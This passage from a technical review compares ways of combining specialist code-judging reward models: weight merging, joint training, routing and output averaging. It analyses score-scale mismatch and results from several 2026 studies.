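Over all pairs, the merged model did worse than the correctness specialist alone, which scored 78.6%. This result depends on the weighting, since more than half of the benchmark's pairs concern correctness. If each criterion counts equally, as the three objectives do in CodeFavor's average, the merged model scores 73.5% and the best specialist, the one for security, scores 71.6%. That lead of 1.9 points is about the same as the merged model's lead in CodeFavor. The studies still disagree about whether a merged model can match each specialist on its own subject.

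With criteria in the prompts, the jointly trained model beat every specialist on that specialist's own criterion, by only one point on speed but by 15 on readability. Without criteria in the prompts, it still beat all the specialists except the one for speed. Part of the reason is that the jointly trained model saw far more pairs, and a change that improves code in one way often improves it in others. For example, Paul and colleagues note that commits made for another purpose frequently fix functional problems too.

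The 12.7-point gap between the merged model and the normal jointly trained one therefore has two parts. Choosing the right specialist every time would give 85.4%, which is 4.4 points below joint training. Even a merge that kept every skill perfectly would have trailed by that much, because the specialists never learned from each other's data. The other 8.3 points come from merging itself.

### Do mismatched score scales explain the loss?

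Paul and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that the specialists' scores had very different scales, since the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the scale. Two different things can vary here.

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this constant can spoil some ways of combining several reward models, such as taking the median or the lowest score. It does no harm if the user averages the scores to compare two programs for the same prompt, because the constant cancels.

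The other is the size of the gaps. Multiplying every score by ten does change the loss, but the best size depends on the training data. The loss is lowest with a typical gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9 if the criterion's labels are 95% predictable, and 1.4 if they are 80% predictable. So a specialist trained on cleaner labels would tend to produce larger gaps, and longer training could widen them further.

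An invented example shows what each kind of mismatch does. Suppose two specialists differ only in their output layers, so averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their scores. Both compare a pair of programs on speed. The speed specialist scores the faster program higher, while the correctness specialist scores the slower one slightly higher.

| Critic | Faster program | Slower program | Gap |
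|---|---|---|---|
| Speed specialist | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Correctness specialist | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.4 |
| Correctness specialist, 100 added | 100.4 | 100.6 | −0.2 |
| Average with the speed specialist | 50.95 | 50.55 | +0.4 |
| Correctness specialist, multiplied by 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Average with the speed specialist | 2.75 | 3.25 | −0.5 |

Multiplying by 10 reverses the verdict, but adding 100 has no effect, so the explanation can work as long as it is about the size of the gaps.

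That makes it puzzling that Paul and colleagues say the μ regularisation term in their loss was too weak to prevent the mismatch. The term penalises the squared sum of the two scores, which is zero for scores of 1 and −1 and also for 10 and −10. It therefore limits the size of the gaps only indirectly, when the two scores don't already sum to zero. *Helping or Herding?* uses the same penalty to fix the constant that can be added to both scores, which it does well. Paul and colleagues tried raising μ from 0.001 to 0.1 and 0.5, and accuracy fell, especially in ranking long lists. A more direct remedy would be to divide each specialist's output weights by its typical gap before merging.

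Mismatched scales also fit the pattern of losses poorly. If the specialist with the large scores had dominated in *Themis*, as it does in the example, the merged model should have kept that specialist's skill almost intact and lost the others. Instead it lost at least 6.7 points on all five criteria. It kept the most skill on correctness, but it doesn't resemble the correctness specialist, since it was 7 points worse on correctness and 11 points better at judging speed. Mismatched scales may have contributed, but they seem unlikely to be the main cause. Paul and colleagues don't report how large the specialists' gaps were, which would settle much of this.

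Scalar models can still work after being merged in easier cases. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) trained copies of a general reward model with two random seeds and averaged their weights. Averaging marginally improved ordinary scalar models on RewardBench. It improved a variant that predicts a distribution of scores by more when that variant was trained with a regression loss, but made it worse when it was trained to maximise the likelihood of the ratings. The copies learned from the same data, so their scales were probably similar, and the result doesn't show what happens when specialists have learned different criteria.

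*DogeRM* (2024) avoids the scale problem in another way, by merging a single reward model with a language model trained for mathematics or code. The language model doesn't produce scores, so there is no second scale to conflict with. Adding a mathematics model improved a Mistral-based reward model's mathematics result on RewardBench by 30%, though too large a share of the added model made performance worse. This method aims to give a critic more knowledge of a subject, not to preserve the judgements of two critics.

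### Would the same problem affect CodeFavor's classifiers?

CodeFavor's classification critics also return a margin, and their loss doesn't force a commit specialist and a revision specialist to have margins of the same size. Three of the four merged classifiers still had a higher average than both specialists, which suggests that differences in score scale aren't enough to ruin a merge.

The mismatch might be milder for two reasons. The classifiers use the language model's existing output layer for the letters "A" and "B", so both specialists start with margins on the same scale. Training on both orders also penalises shifting all the margins by a constant, because such a shift would make a critic favour one position. The *Themis* specialists probably shared a starting scale too, if all five began from the general preference model that Paul and colleagues train first.

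A bigger difference is the effect of one specialist dominating the merged model. CodeFavor's two specialists both judge all three objectives and presumably agree on most pairs, so a merged model that mostly followed one of them would lose little accuracy. In *Themis*, following the wrong specialist would be a serious problem, since the memory specialist was right on only 56.3% of readability pairs, barely better than guessing.

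One of CodeFavor's merges looks as if a single specialist had dominated. Mistral-7B's merged classifier scored 62.4% on correctness, 64.8% on efficiency and 95.7% on security. The revision specialist scored 64.1%, 64.8% and 94.7%, and the commit specialist scored 55.5%, 69.3% and 83.1%. The merged critic is therefore within two points of the revision specialist on all three measures. Mismatched margins would produce this pattern, but so could a larger task vector or chance. The revision specialist was the better critic overall, so the merged critic's average hardly suffered.

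Differences in scale are less of a problem for the generative critics because their verdicts are words or numbers from 1 to 5, which mean the same for every specialist. Their token probabilities can still differ in sharpness, but the mixed merge in *Prometheus 2* worked anyway.

### Other differences between the three merges

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | CodeFavor | Prometheus 2 | Themis |
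|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists merged | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Difference between them | source of the pairs | judging format | criterion |
| Criteria each one learned | many | about 1,000 | one |
| Output | letter, or text with a verdict | text with a score or verdict | one number per program |
| Merging method | plain average | DARE, then average | TIES |
| Merged critic against the best specialist for each task | about even | even or better | 7 to 13 points worse |

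The number of specialists could explain much of this. By the previous section's formula, each specialist keeps 75% of its gain when two are merged but only 36% when five are, and Khan and colleagues measured a similar decline.

This calculation can be done roughly for *Themis*. Paul and colleagues don't give scores for the model before it learned from code pairs, so the baseline used here for each criterion is the average score of the other four specialists. On speed, those four averaged 61.7%, the speed specialist scored 82.7% and the merged model scored 70.0%, so the merged model kept 40% of the specialist's advantage over the baseline. It kept 56% for correctness, 48% for security, 25% for readability and 23% for memory. The average across the five criteria is 38%, close to the 36% that the simple model predicts.

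The agreement is partly luck, because the model describes a plain average and TIES should dilute large changes less. But it shows that a loss of this size is unsurprising when merging five specialists, even if their scores are all on the same scale.

TIES itself is a less likely cause. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, it was worse than a plain average for scoring (0.614 against 0.652) and slightly better for pairs. The loss in scoring was modest, but their merge had only two specialists. With five, signs can conflict more often, and TIES discards the smaller side each time.

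Whether the specialists learned to use the criterion in the prompt may matter more. In CodeFavor and *Prometheus 2*, every specialist was trained on many criteria and had to use the prompt to determine which one applied. Averaging two such critics should preserve that ability. A *Themis* specialist could ignore the criterion because it always had to learn the same kind of answer. The merged model therefore has five sets of preferences but has never had to learn when to use each one.

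This can't be the full explanation either. The jointly trained model whose prompts didn't state the criterion still scored 87.9%. Most of the benchmark's pairs evidently don't require a trade-off between criteria, so a critic with a good general sense of code quality can do well on all of them. Joint training builds that general sense because every update has to fit with what the model has learned from the other criteria. The specialists learned separately, and merging them doesn't correct the speed specialist's poor judgement of readability.

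Paul and colleagues could distinguish between most of these explanations without further training, using the models they already have. They could merge the specialists two at a time to measure the effect of how many are merged, use a plain average to measure the effect of TIES, and rescale the output layers to test the explanation they propose.

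## When do joint training or separate specialists beat a merged model?

Joint training usually beats merging when a developer can pool all the data, and separate specialists often beat it when the user knows which one to use. Five studies from 2026 tested one or both of these alternatives on small models. None trained critics to choose the better of two programs, but they include comparisons that the studies of merged critics left out, such as averaging the specialists' outputs or sending each question to a single specialist.

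### Clone detectors

Two programs are clones if they do the same job, even when they look different or use different languages. A clone detector takes both programs as input and outputs yes or no in one step, much as CodeFavor's classification critics output "A" or "B".

*A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of UniXcoder, a code model with roughly 125 million parameters. One was trained on 901,000 pairs of Java programs, and the other on 485,000 pairs, each matching a Java program with a Python program. The paper merged these two specialists and also trained a joint model on all the pairs.

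They measured performance by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported clones that are real) and recall R (the share of real clones that the model reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Model | Java pairs | Java–Python pairs | Average of the two | Unseen machine-written clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java specialist | 0.940 | 0.269 | 0.605 | 0.390 |
| Java–Python specialist | 0.259 | 0.924 | 0.592 | 0.410 |
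| Plain average | 0.893 | 0.801 | 0.847 | – |
| TIES | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.865 | 0.450 |
| WUDI | 0.935 | 0.863 | 0.899 | 0.248 |
| Joint training | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.151 |

(WUDI searches each layer for the merged change that interferes least with the specialists' own changes.)

The TIES merge reached 93% of the joint model's average score. It also kept most of each specialist's advantage over the other, 93% on Java pairs and 87% on Java–Python pairs. That is far more than the merge of five code critics in *Themis* kept, though this merge combined only two models.

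Still, these two kinds of pairs don't require a merged model, because a few lines of code can check whether a pair contains Python and call the matching specialist. That would give an average F1 of 0.932, slightly above joint training and well above every merge.

The main argument for merging is therefore the last column of the table, which shows results on 10,000 Java pairs that none of the detectors had trained on. Half of the pairs are clones written by a language model. Roy and colleagues conclude that merging generalises up to four times better than joint training. That figure compares the joint UniXcoder model with a merge that used a different base model, CodeBERT, and scored 0.609. When both use the same base model, the ratio is about three.

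Even that ratio is misleading, because both models' reports of clones were hardly better than guesses. The joint model and the UniXcoder merge each had a precision of about 0.52 on a test where half of the pairs were clones. The published precision and recall imply that the joint model classified about 50% of the pairs correctly and the merged model about 51%. The merged model had a higher F1 because it labelled about 45% of the pairs as clones, against 9% for the joint model. Labelling every pair as a clone would give an F1 of 0.667, higher than that of any model in the study. The test shows that joint training made the detector less likely to report unfamiliar clones, but it doesn't show that merging made it better at recognising them.

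### A decision model with four added skills

Khan and colleagues compared more of the alternatives on the multiple-choice model described earlier. They started with a general model fine-tuned on 2,818 examples. They trained each specialist on those examples plus extra ones for one skill: handling misleading option names, sorting personnel requests, ignoring instructions planted in the text, or handling long texts full of irrelevant words. The joint model was trained on all of these examples.

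The table shows the average share of the four specialists' gains over the general model that each method kept. General accuracy is accuracy on 743 questions that don't test the added skills.

| Method | Gains kept | Change in general accuracy | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 52% | +1.7 | 1 |
| Task vectors added at half size | 75% | +1.1 | 1 |
| Task vectors added in full | 42% | −9.0 | 1 |
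| DARE (dropping 90%), then added in full | 38% | −9.5 | 1 |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 | 1 |
| Average of the specialists' output probabilities | 28% | +2.0 | 4 |
| Answer of the most confident specialist | 54% | +2.4 | 4 |
| Joint training, two runs | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 | 1 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the figures above 100% to the data each model saw. A specialist sees only its own extra examples, while the joint model can also learn from those of the other three. No merge came close, with the best, an enlarged version of TIES, reaching 76% and task vectors at half size reaching 75%. Both results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers found those settings by comparing results on the test questions.

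Most of the benefit of TIES came from resolving sign conflicts. That step alone kept 59% of the gains, while trimming alone kept 31%. These differences are fairly uncertain, because replacing one specialist with a copy trained from another random seed changed the plain average's result by up to 8 points and the full sum's by up to 23. The gap of more than 50 points between joint training and TIES is too large to come from changing the seed.

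Averaging the specialists' outputs took four times as much computation as averaging their weights and kept only about half as much of the gains. Khan and colleagues suggest that the other specialists outweigh the one that has the relevant skill. Using only the most confident specialist's answer avoids this, but did no better than the plain average of the weights.

*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) found the opposite ranking, with averaging outputs doing better than any method of merging weights. Because these results conflict, it is hard to predict whether averaging or merging will work better for a new set of specialists.

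Joint training also took less compute, if we count the compute used to train the specialists. In each pass over the data, the four specialists together trained on 13,998 examples, because each one repeated the general examples, while the joint model trained on 5,544. But if a developer already has the specialists and wants to add a fifth skill of similar size, training a new specialist takes less compute. It would train on about 3,600 examples per pass, compared with about 6,300 for a new joint model.

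All the data in this study are synthetic and labeled by a language model, and each skill's test resembles its training examples. The comparison is fair in that respect, but the results may overstate how well any of the methods would work on real requests.

### Customer-support models

The advantage of joint training over specialists disappears in a study with larger models and more varied tasks. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Shashi Bhushan TN (2026) fine-tuned thirteen language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on customer-support tasks. Four use public data and four use a company's own call transcripts. Some tasks involve choosing a category, such as the customer's intent, and others involve writing text, such as a summary.

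Averaged over the thirteen models, the specialists scored 1.2 points higher than the jointly trained models on the public tasks and 0.9 points higher on the company's tasks. The largest gap was 6.5 points, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. So one jointly trained model did nearly as well as four specialists, but training on the other tasks' data helped little.

Laskar and colleagues also merged several specialists with TIES. The merged models did worse than joint training on the public tasks, and merging four specialists instead of three did not raise the average score. Laskar and colleagues conclude that merging can't replace joint training here.

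Merging one specialist with its own base model worked much better. The aim was to restore skills a model can lose when it is trained on a single task. For example, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to name the outcome of a call scored 84.4 on that task but only 3.5 on meeting summaries, where the base model scored 52.4.

The table shows the average effect of replacing specialists with an equal mix of specialist and base model. The columns are the base models, from smallest to largest.

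| Change in score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public suite, specialist's own task | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Public suite, other tasks | +4.3 | +4.0 | +14.8 | +6.9 | +13.1 |
| Company suite, specialist's own task | −9.6 | −6.4 | −1.1 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| Company suite, other tasks | +2.0 | +7.0 | +9.1 | +10.9 | +16.3 |

At 4 billion parameters and above, the mix lost at most 2.6 points on the specialist's own task. An equal mix isn't always the best choice. With 30% of the specialist's change, the call-outcome model scored 82.2, keeping 94% of the specialist's gain over the base model. With 20%, it scored 77.8, and its meeting summaries stayed at the base model's level.

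The specialist had evidently moved much further from the base model than its task required. This helps explain why mixing it with the base does so little harm, but it doesn't make merging several specialists safe. The base model could already do all four tasks to some extent, so mixing it back in restores an existing ability. A second specialist adds its own side effects, which in this study included losing the ability to write a summary.

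A developer can also train one model on the tasks in sequence, which requires only one dataset at a time. When Laskar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the first task, naming the customer's intent, fell from 99.5% to 25.9% after training on the fourth. It fell only to 78.6% when they trained just an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged base model. Accuracy on intent was 98.9% when they reversed the order and trained on it last, so the loss depends heavily on which task the model learned most recently.

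### Agents that barely specialised

The clearest tie between merging and joint training is in McClendon's comparison of Qwen3-8B agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks in simulated apps. Reinforcement learning was used to train one specialist on easier tasks, another on harder tasks, and a joint model on both. The test has 57 easier tasks, 48 harder ones, and 63 very hard ones that almost no model solved.

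| Model | Easier tasks solved | Harder tasks solved | All 168 tasks | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8% | 2.1% | 6.6% | – |
| Easier-task specialist | 31.6% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Harder-task specialist | 29.8% | 10.4% | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| Merged with TIES | 35.1% | 8.3% | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| Merged with RAM+ | 36.8% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 36.8% | 10.4% | 16.1% | 0.539 |

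(RAM+ averages the changes that both specialists made and slightly enlarges those that only one made.)

The joint model solved 12 tasks that the TIES merge failed, and the merge solved 9 that the joint model failed. This difference could easily be due to chance. The split against RAM+ was even closer, at 14 to 13.

However, the two specialists differed by only one easier task and three harder ones, so the merged model had few separate skills to preserve. Combining a critic of speed with a critic of readability is much harder.

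The partial-credit column gives the average share of a task's checks that the agent passed. On this finer measure, the joint model beat both merges by more than chance variation in the choice of tasks would explain. McClendon warns against relying on this result, partly because the harder-task specialist also beat the merges on partial credit but solved fewer tasks. However, it solved only one to three fewer, and the joint model was ahead on both measures. A better reason for caution is that each model was trained only once. Even so, these results are weak evidence that merging equals joint training, and at most suggest that the difference is small when the specialists are alike.

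### Sending each question to its own specialist

Routing means keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to one of them. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing* found that routing did better than both merging weights and averaging outputs, but needed moderately more computing resources. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) gives some evidence about when the difference is large.

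Gilestro trained three adapters on a fixed Qwen2.5 model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On difficult versions of these tasks at 7 billion parameters, the averaged model scored 0.41 overall, the same as the best single specialist. Routing scored 0.50 and led in all three training runs. The gap was wider on a different base model with 1.7 billion parameters, where routing scored 0.33 and averaging scored 0.17.

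On easy tasks, merged models beat every specialist overall, by 0.65 to 0.59 at 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.87 to 0.81 at 7 billion. The larger averaged model got almost everything right on two of the three kinds of task, so routing had little left to improve. Gilestro concludes that the gain from routing depends on how far the averaged model scores below what the specialists would reach together. Neither model size nor task difficulty alone determines that gap, because the smallest model gained from routing even on easy tasks.

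These results assume that every question reaches the right specialist. To see how much a few mistakes matter, suppose the right specialist scores s, a wrong one scores w and the merged model scores m. A router that chooses correctly with probability p scores

p s + (1 − p) w.

This exceeds m if

p > (m − w) / (s − w).

The right-hand side is the share of the right specialist's advantage over the wrong one that the merged model keeps. The better the merged model, the more accurate the router must be for separate specialists to beat it.

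For the clone detectors, the average score is 0.932 for the right specialist (s), 0.264 for the wrong one (w) and 0.865 for the merged model (m), so a router would have to choose correctly about 90% of the time to match the merged model. This figure is approximate because F1 scores don't average exactly. Recognising Python is easy enough for a router to reach that accuracy. The five-way merge in *Themis* kept only about 38% of its specialists' advantage on average, so a router that chose the wrong specialist half the time would still beat it.

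Gilestro also tested repeated merging. Three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model each learned one new skill per round for six rounds, while practising earlier ones. When every copy had to merge with another after each round, average accuracy over all six skills peaked at 0.65 and ended at 0.27. Copies that never merged finished at 0.80, as did a single model that learned all the skills. Copies that merged only when the result did better on held-out questions than the unmerged copy finished at 0.79, so checking each merge prevented the damage, but merging didn't raise the final score.

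### Predicting the loss before merging

Since some merges do serious harm, it would help to identify them in advance. Gilestro's method is to ask both specialists the same questions before merging and count how often they confidently disagree:

confident disagreement = questions where the answers differ and both specialists are confident / all questions.

Disagreement between specialists should matter less to a merged critic when one of them barely favors either program. Suppose one specialist scores program B above program A by 2.0, and the other scores A above B by only 0.1. If merging roughly averages these margins, the merged critic favors B by about 0.95, so the larger margin determines the choice. If the second specialist instead scores A higher by 2.0, the margins cancel and the merged critic has no basis for choosing.

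Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of specialists from 13 different training set-ups. Some pairs had learned contradictory answers to the same questions, some had trained for longer on unrelated tasks, and some shared training data without any contradiction. Gilestro measured the loss from merging by subtracting the merged model's accuracy from the accuracy of using each task's own specialist.

Across the pairs, confident disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the accuracy lost in merging. Counting every disagreement, confident or not, gave 0.45, so requiring confidence made no real difference. A correlation of this size is useful for picking out pairs that may merge badly, but it is too weak to predict how much accuracy a particular merge will lose.

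The similarity of the specialists' weight changes was not a useful predictor. It seemed to be the best one in an early version of the experiment, with a correlation of 0.60, but in that version the pairs with contradictory training also shared the most training questions. Once Gilestro added pairs that shared questions without contradicting each other, the correlation fell to 0.03. *MergeSE* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also reports a lower cosine similarity for two compatible clone detectors (0.077) than for two that started from different base models (0.102). Its merging tool rejected the second pair because their designs and vocabularies didn't match.

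In Gilestro's experiments, merging did the most damage when the specialists had learned contradictory conventions. When a question didn't specify a sort order, one specialist had learned to sort the list in ascending order and the other in descending order. Each scored 0.23 to 0.25 on such questions, while the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs. Merging specialists trained on unrelated tasks did no harm, and the merged model was better when those specialists had trained for twelve passes over the data instead of one.

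Crisostomi reports a less favourable result for long training. Merging fully trained specialists did no better than merging specialists trained for a single pass. He explains that as training continues, a specialist's changes resemble those from joint training less and less. It isn't clear which result would hold for code critics.

Other studies have proposed different warning signs:

- *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much a merge will disturb the specialists. A threshold on this estimate caught five of seven merges that did worse than the base model, with no false alarms among fifteen harmless ones. It then predicted 12 of 14 new cases correctly. The share of weights with conflicting signs pointed in the wrong direction, which is awkward for TIES.
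- *Will it Merge?* (2026) finds that a skill survives merging better if the base model already had some of the knowledge. Khan and colleagues found no such relation, but they had only four skills to compare.
- *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the partner and the merging method as well as on the individual model, so a specialist has no fixed ability to merge.

Disagreement is the easiest of these measures to apply to code critics. A developer would show both critics the same program pairs, with the same criterion in the prompt, and count how often they choose different programs. A classification critic needs only one token per pair, and its margin gives the confidence. The criterion must be the same because two critics can correctly choose different programs if one is judging speed and the other readability. The method would detect a readability specialist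 that still picks the clearer program when the prompt asks about speed.

### Choosing a code critic by criterion

Routing is often trivial for code critics, because the software that writes a prompt such as "judge by security" can also call the security specialist. Merging then gives up that specialist's whole advantage over the merged critic, which was 8.3 points over all pairs in *Themis*. In CodeFavor, whose specialists differ only in the source of their data, picking the better specialist for each criterion would have scored slightly lower than merging.

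Saving memory can justify that drawback of a merged critic. Five critics with 8 billion parameters each take about 80 GB at two bytes per weight, while one takes 16 GB. But a training run that rewards only security needs only the security critic in memory. Adapters save memory even when all five critics have to be available. An adapter of the type used in these studies stores the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an inner size of 16, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. At that ratio, five adapters would add less than 1 GB to the shared base model.

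Adapters don't always learn as much as full fine-tuning. On the company tasks in the customer-support study, adapter specialists based on Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0, compared with 69.1 for full fine-tuning. With Qwen3.5-9B, the adapters did slightly better than full fine-tuning, averaging 68.6 against 67.6. A developer would have to check whether using adapters instead of full fine-tuning hurts the specialists' performance more than merging them would.

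Merging could also help if one skill improves another. *Prometheus 2* found such a benefit for two judging formats, and in *Themis* joint training beat the specialists on their own criteria. Routing can't provide this benefit, because each specialist is trained separately. But when the data are available, joint training is a more reliable way to get it than merging. The clone detectors gained nothing from each other's data even with joint training, perhaps because each already had hundreds of thousands of examples. Transfer seems more likely when the criteria overlap and some have little data.

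The case for merging is strongest when data can't be pooled. One company may have private records of security faults and another private measurements of speed. They can't do ordinary joint training, but each could train a critic from the same public base model and share only the weights. They could then merge the critics or keep both and route each input to the relevant one. Merging is preferable only if they need a single small model, or if the merged model scores higher on their own test pairs.

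When a user asks which program is better overall, or names several criteria at once, it is not obvious which specialist should handle the request. The user could run every specialist and take a vote, but the others could again outvote the specialist that found a serious fault. A merged or jointly trained critic at least gives a single verdict without a vote. None of the five studies tests such requests, so a developer would need program pairs with known overall preferences to find out whether that verdict is better than the vote.
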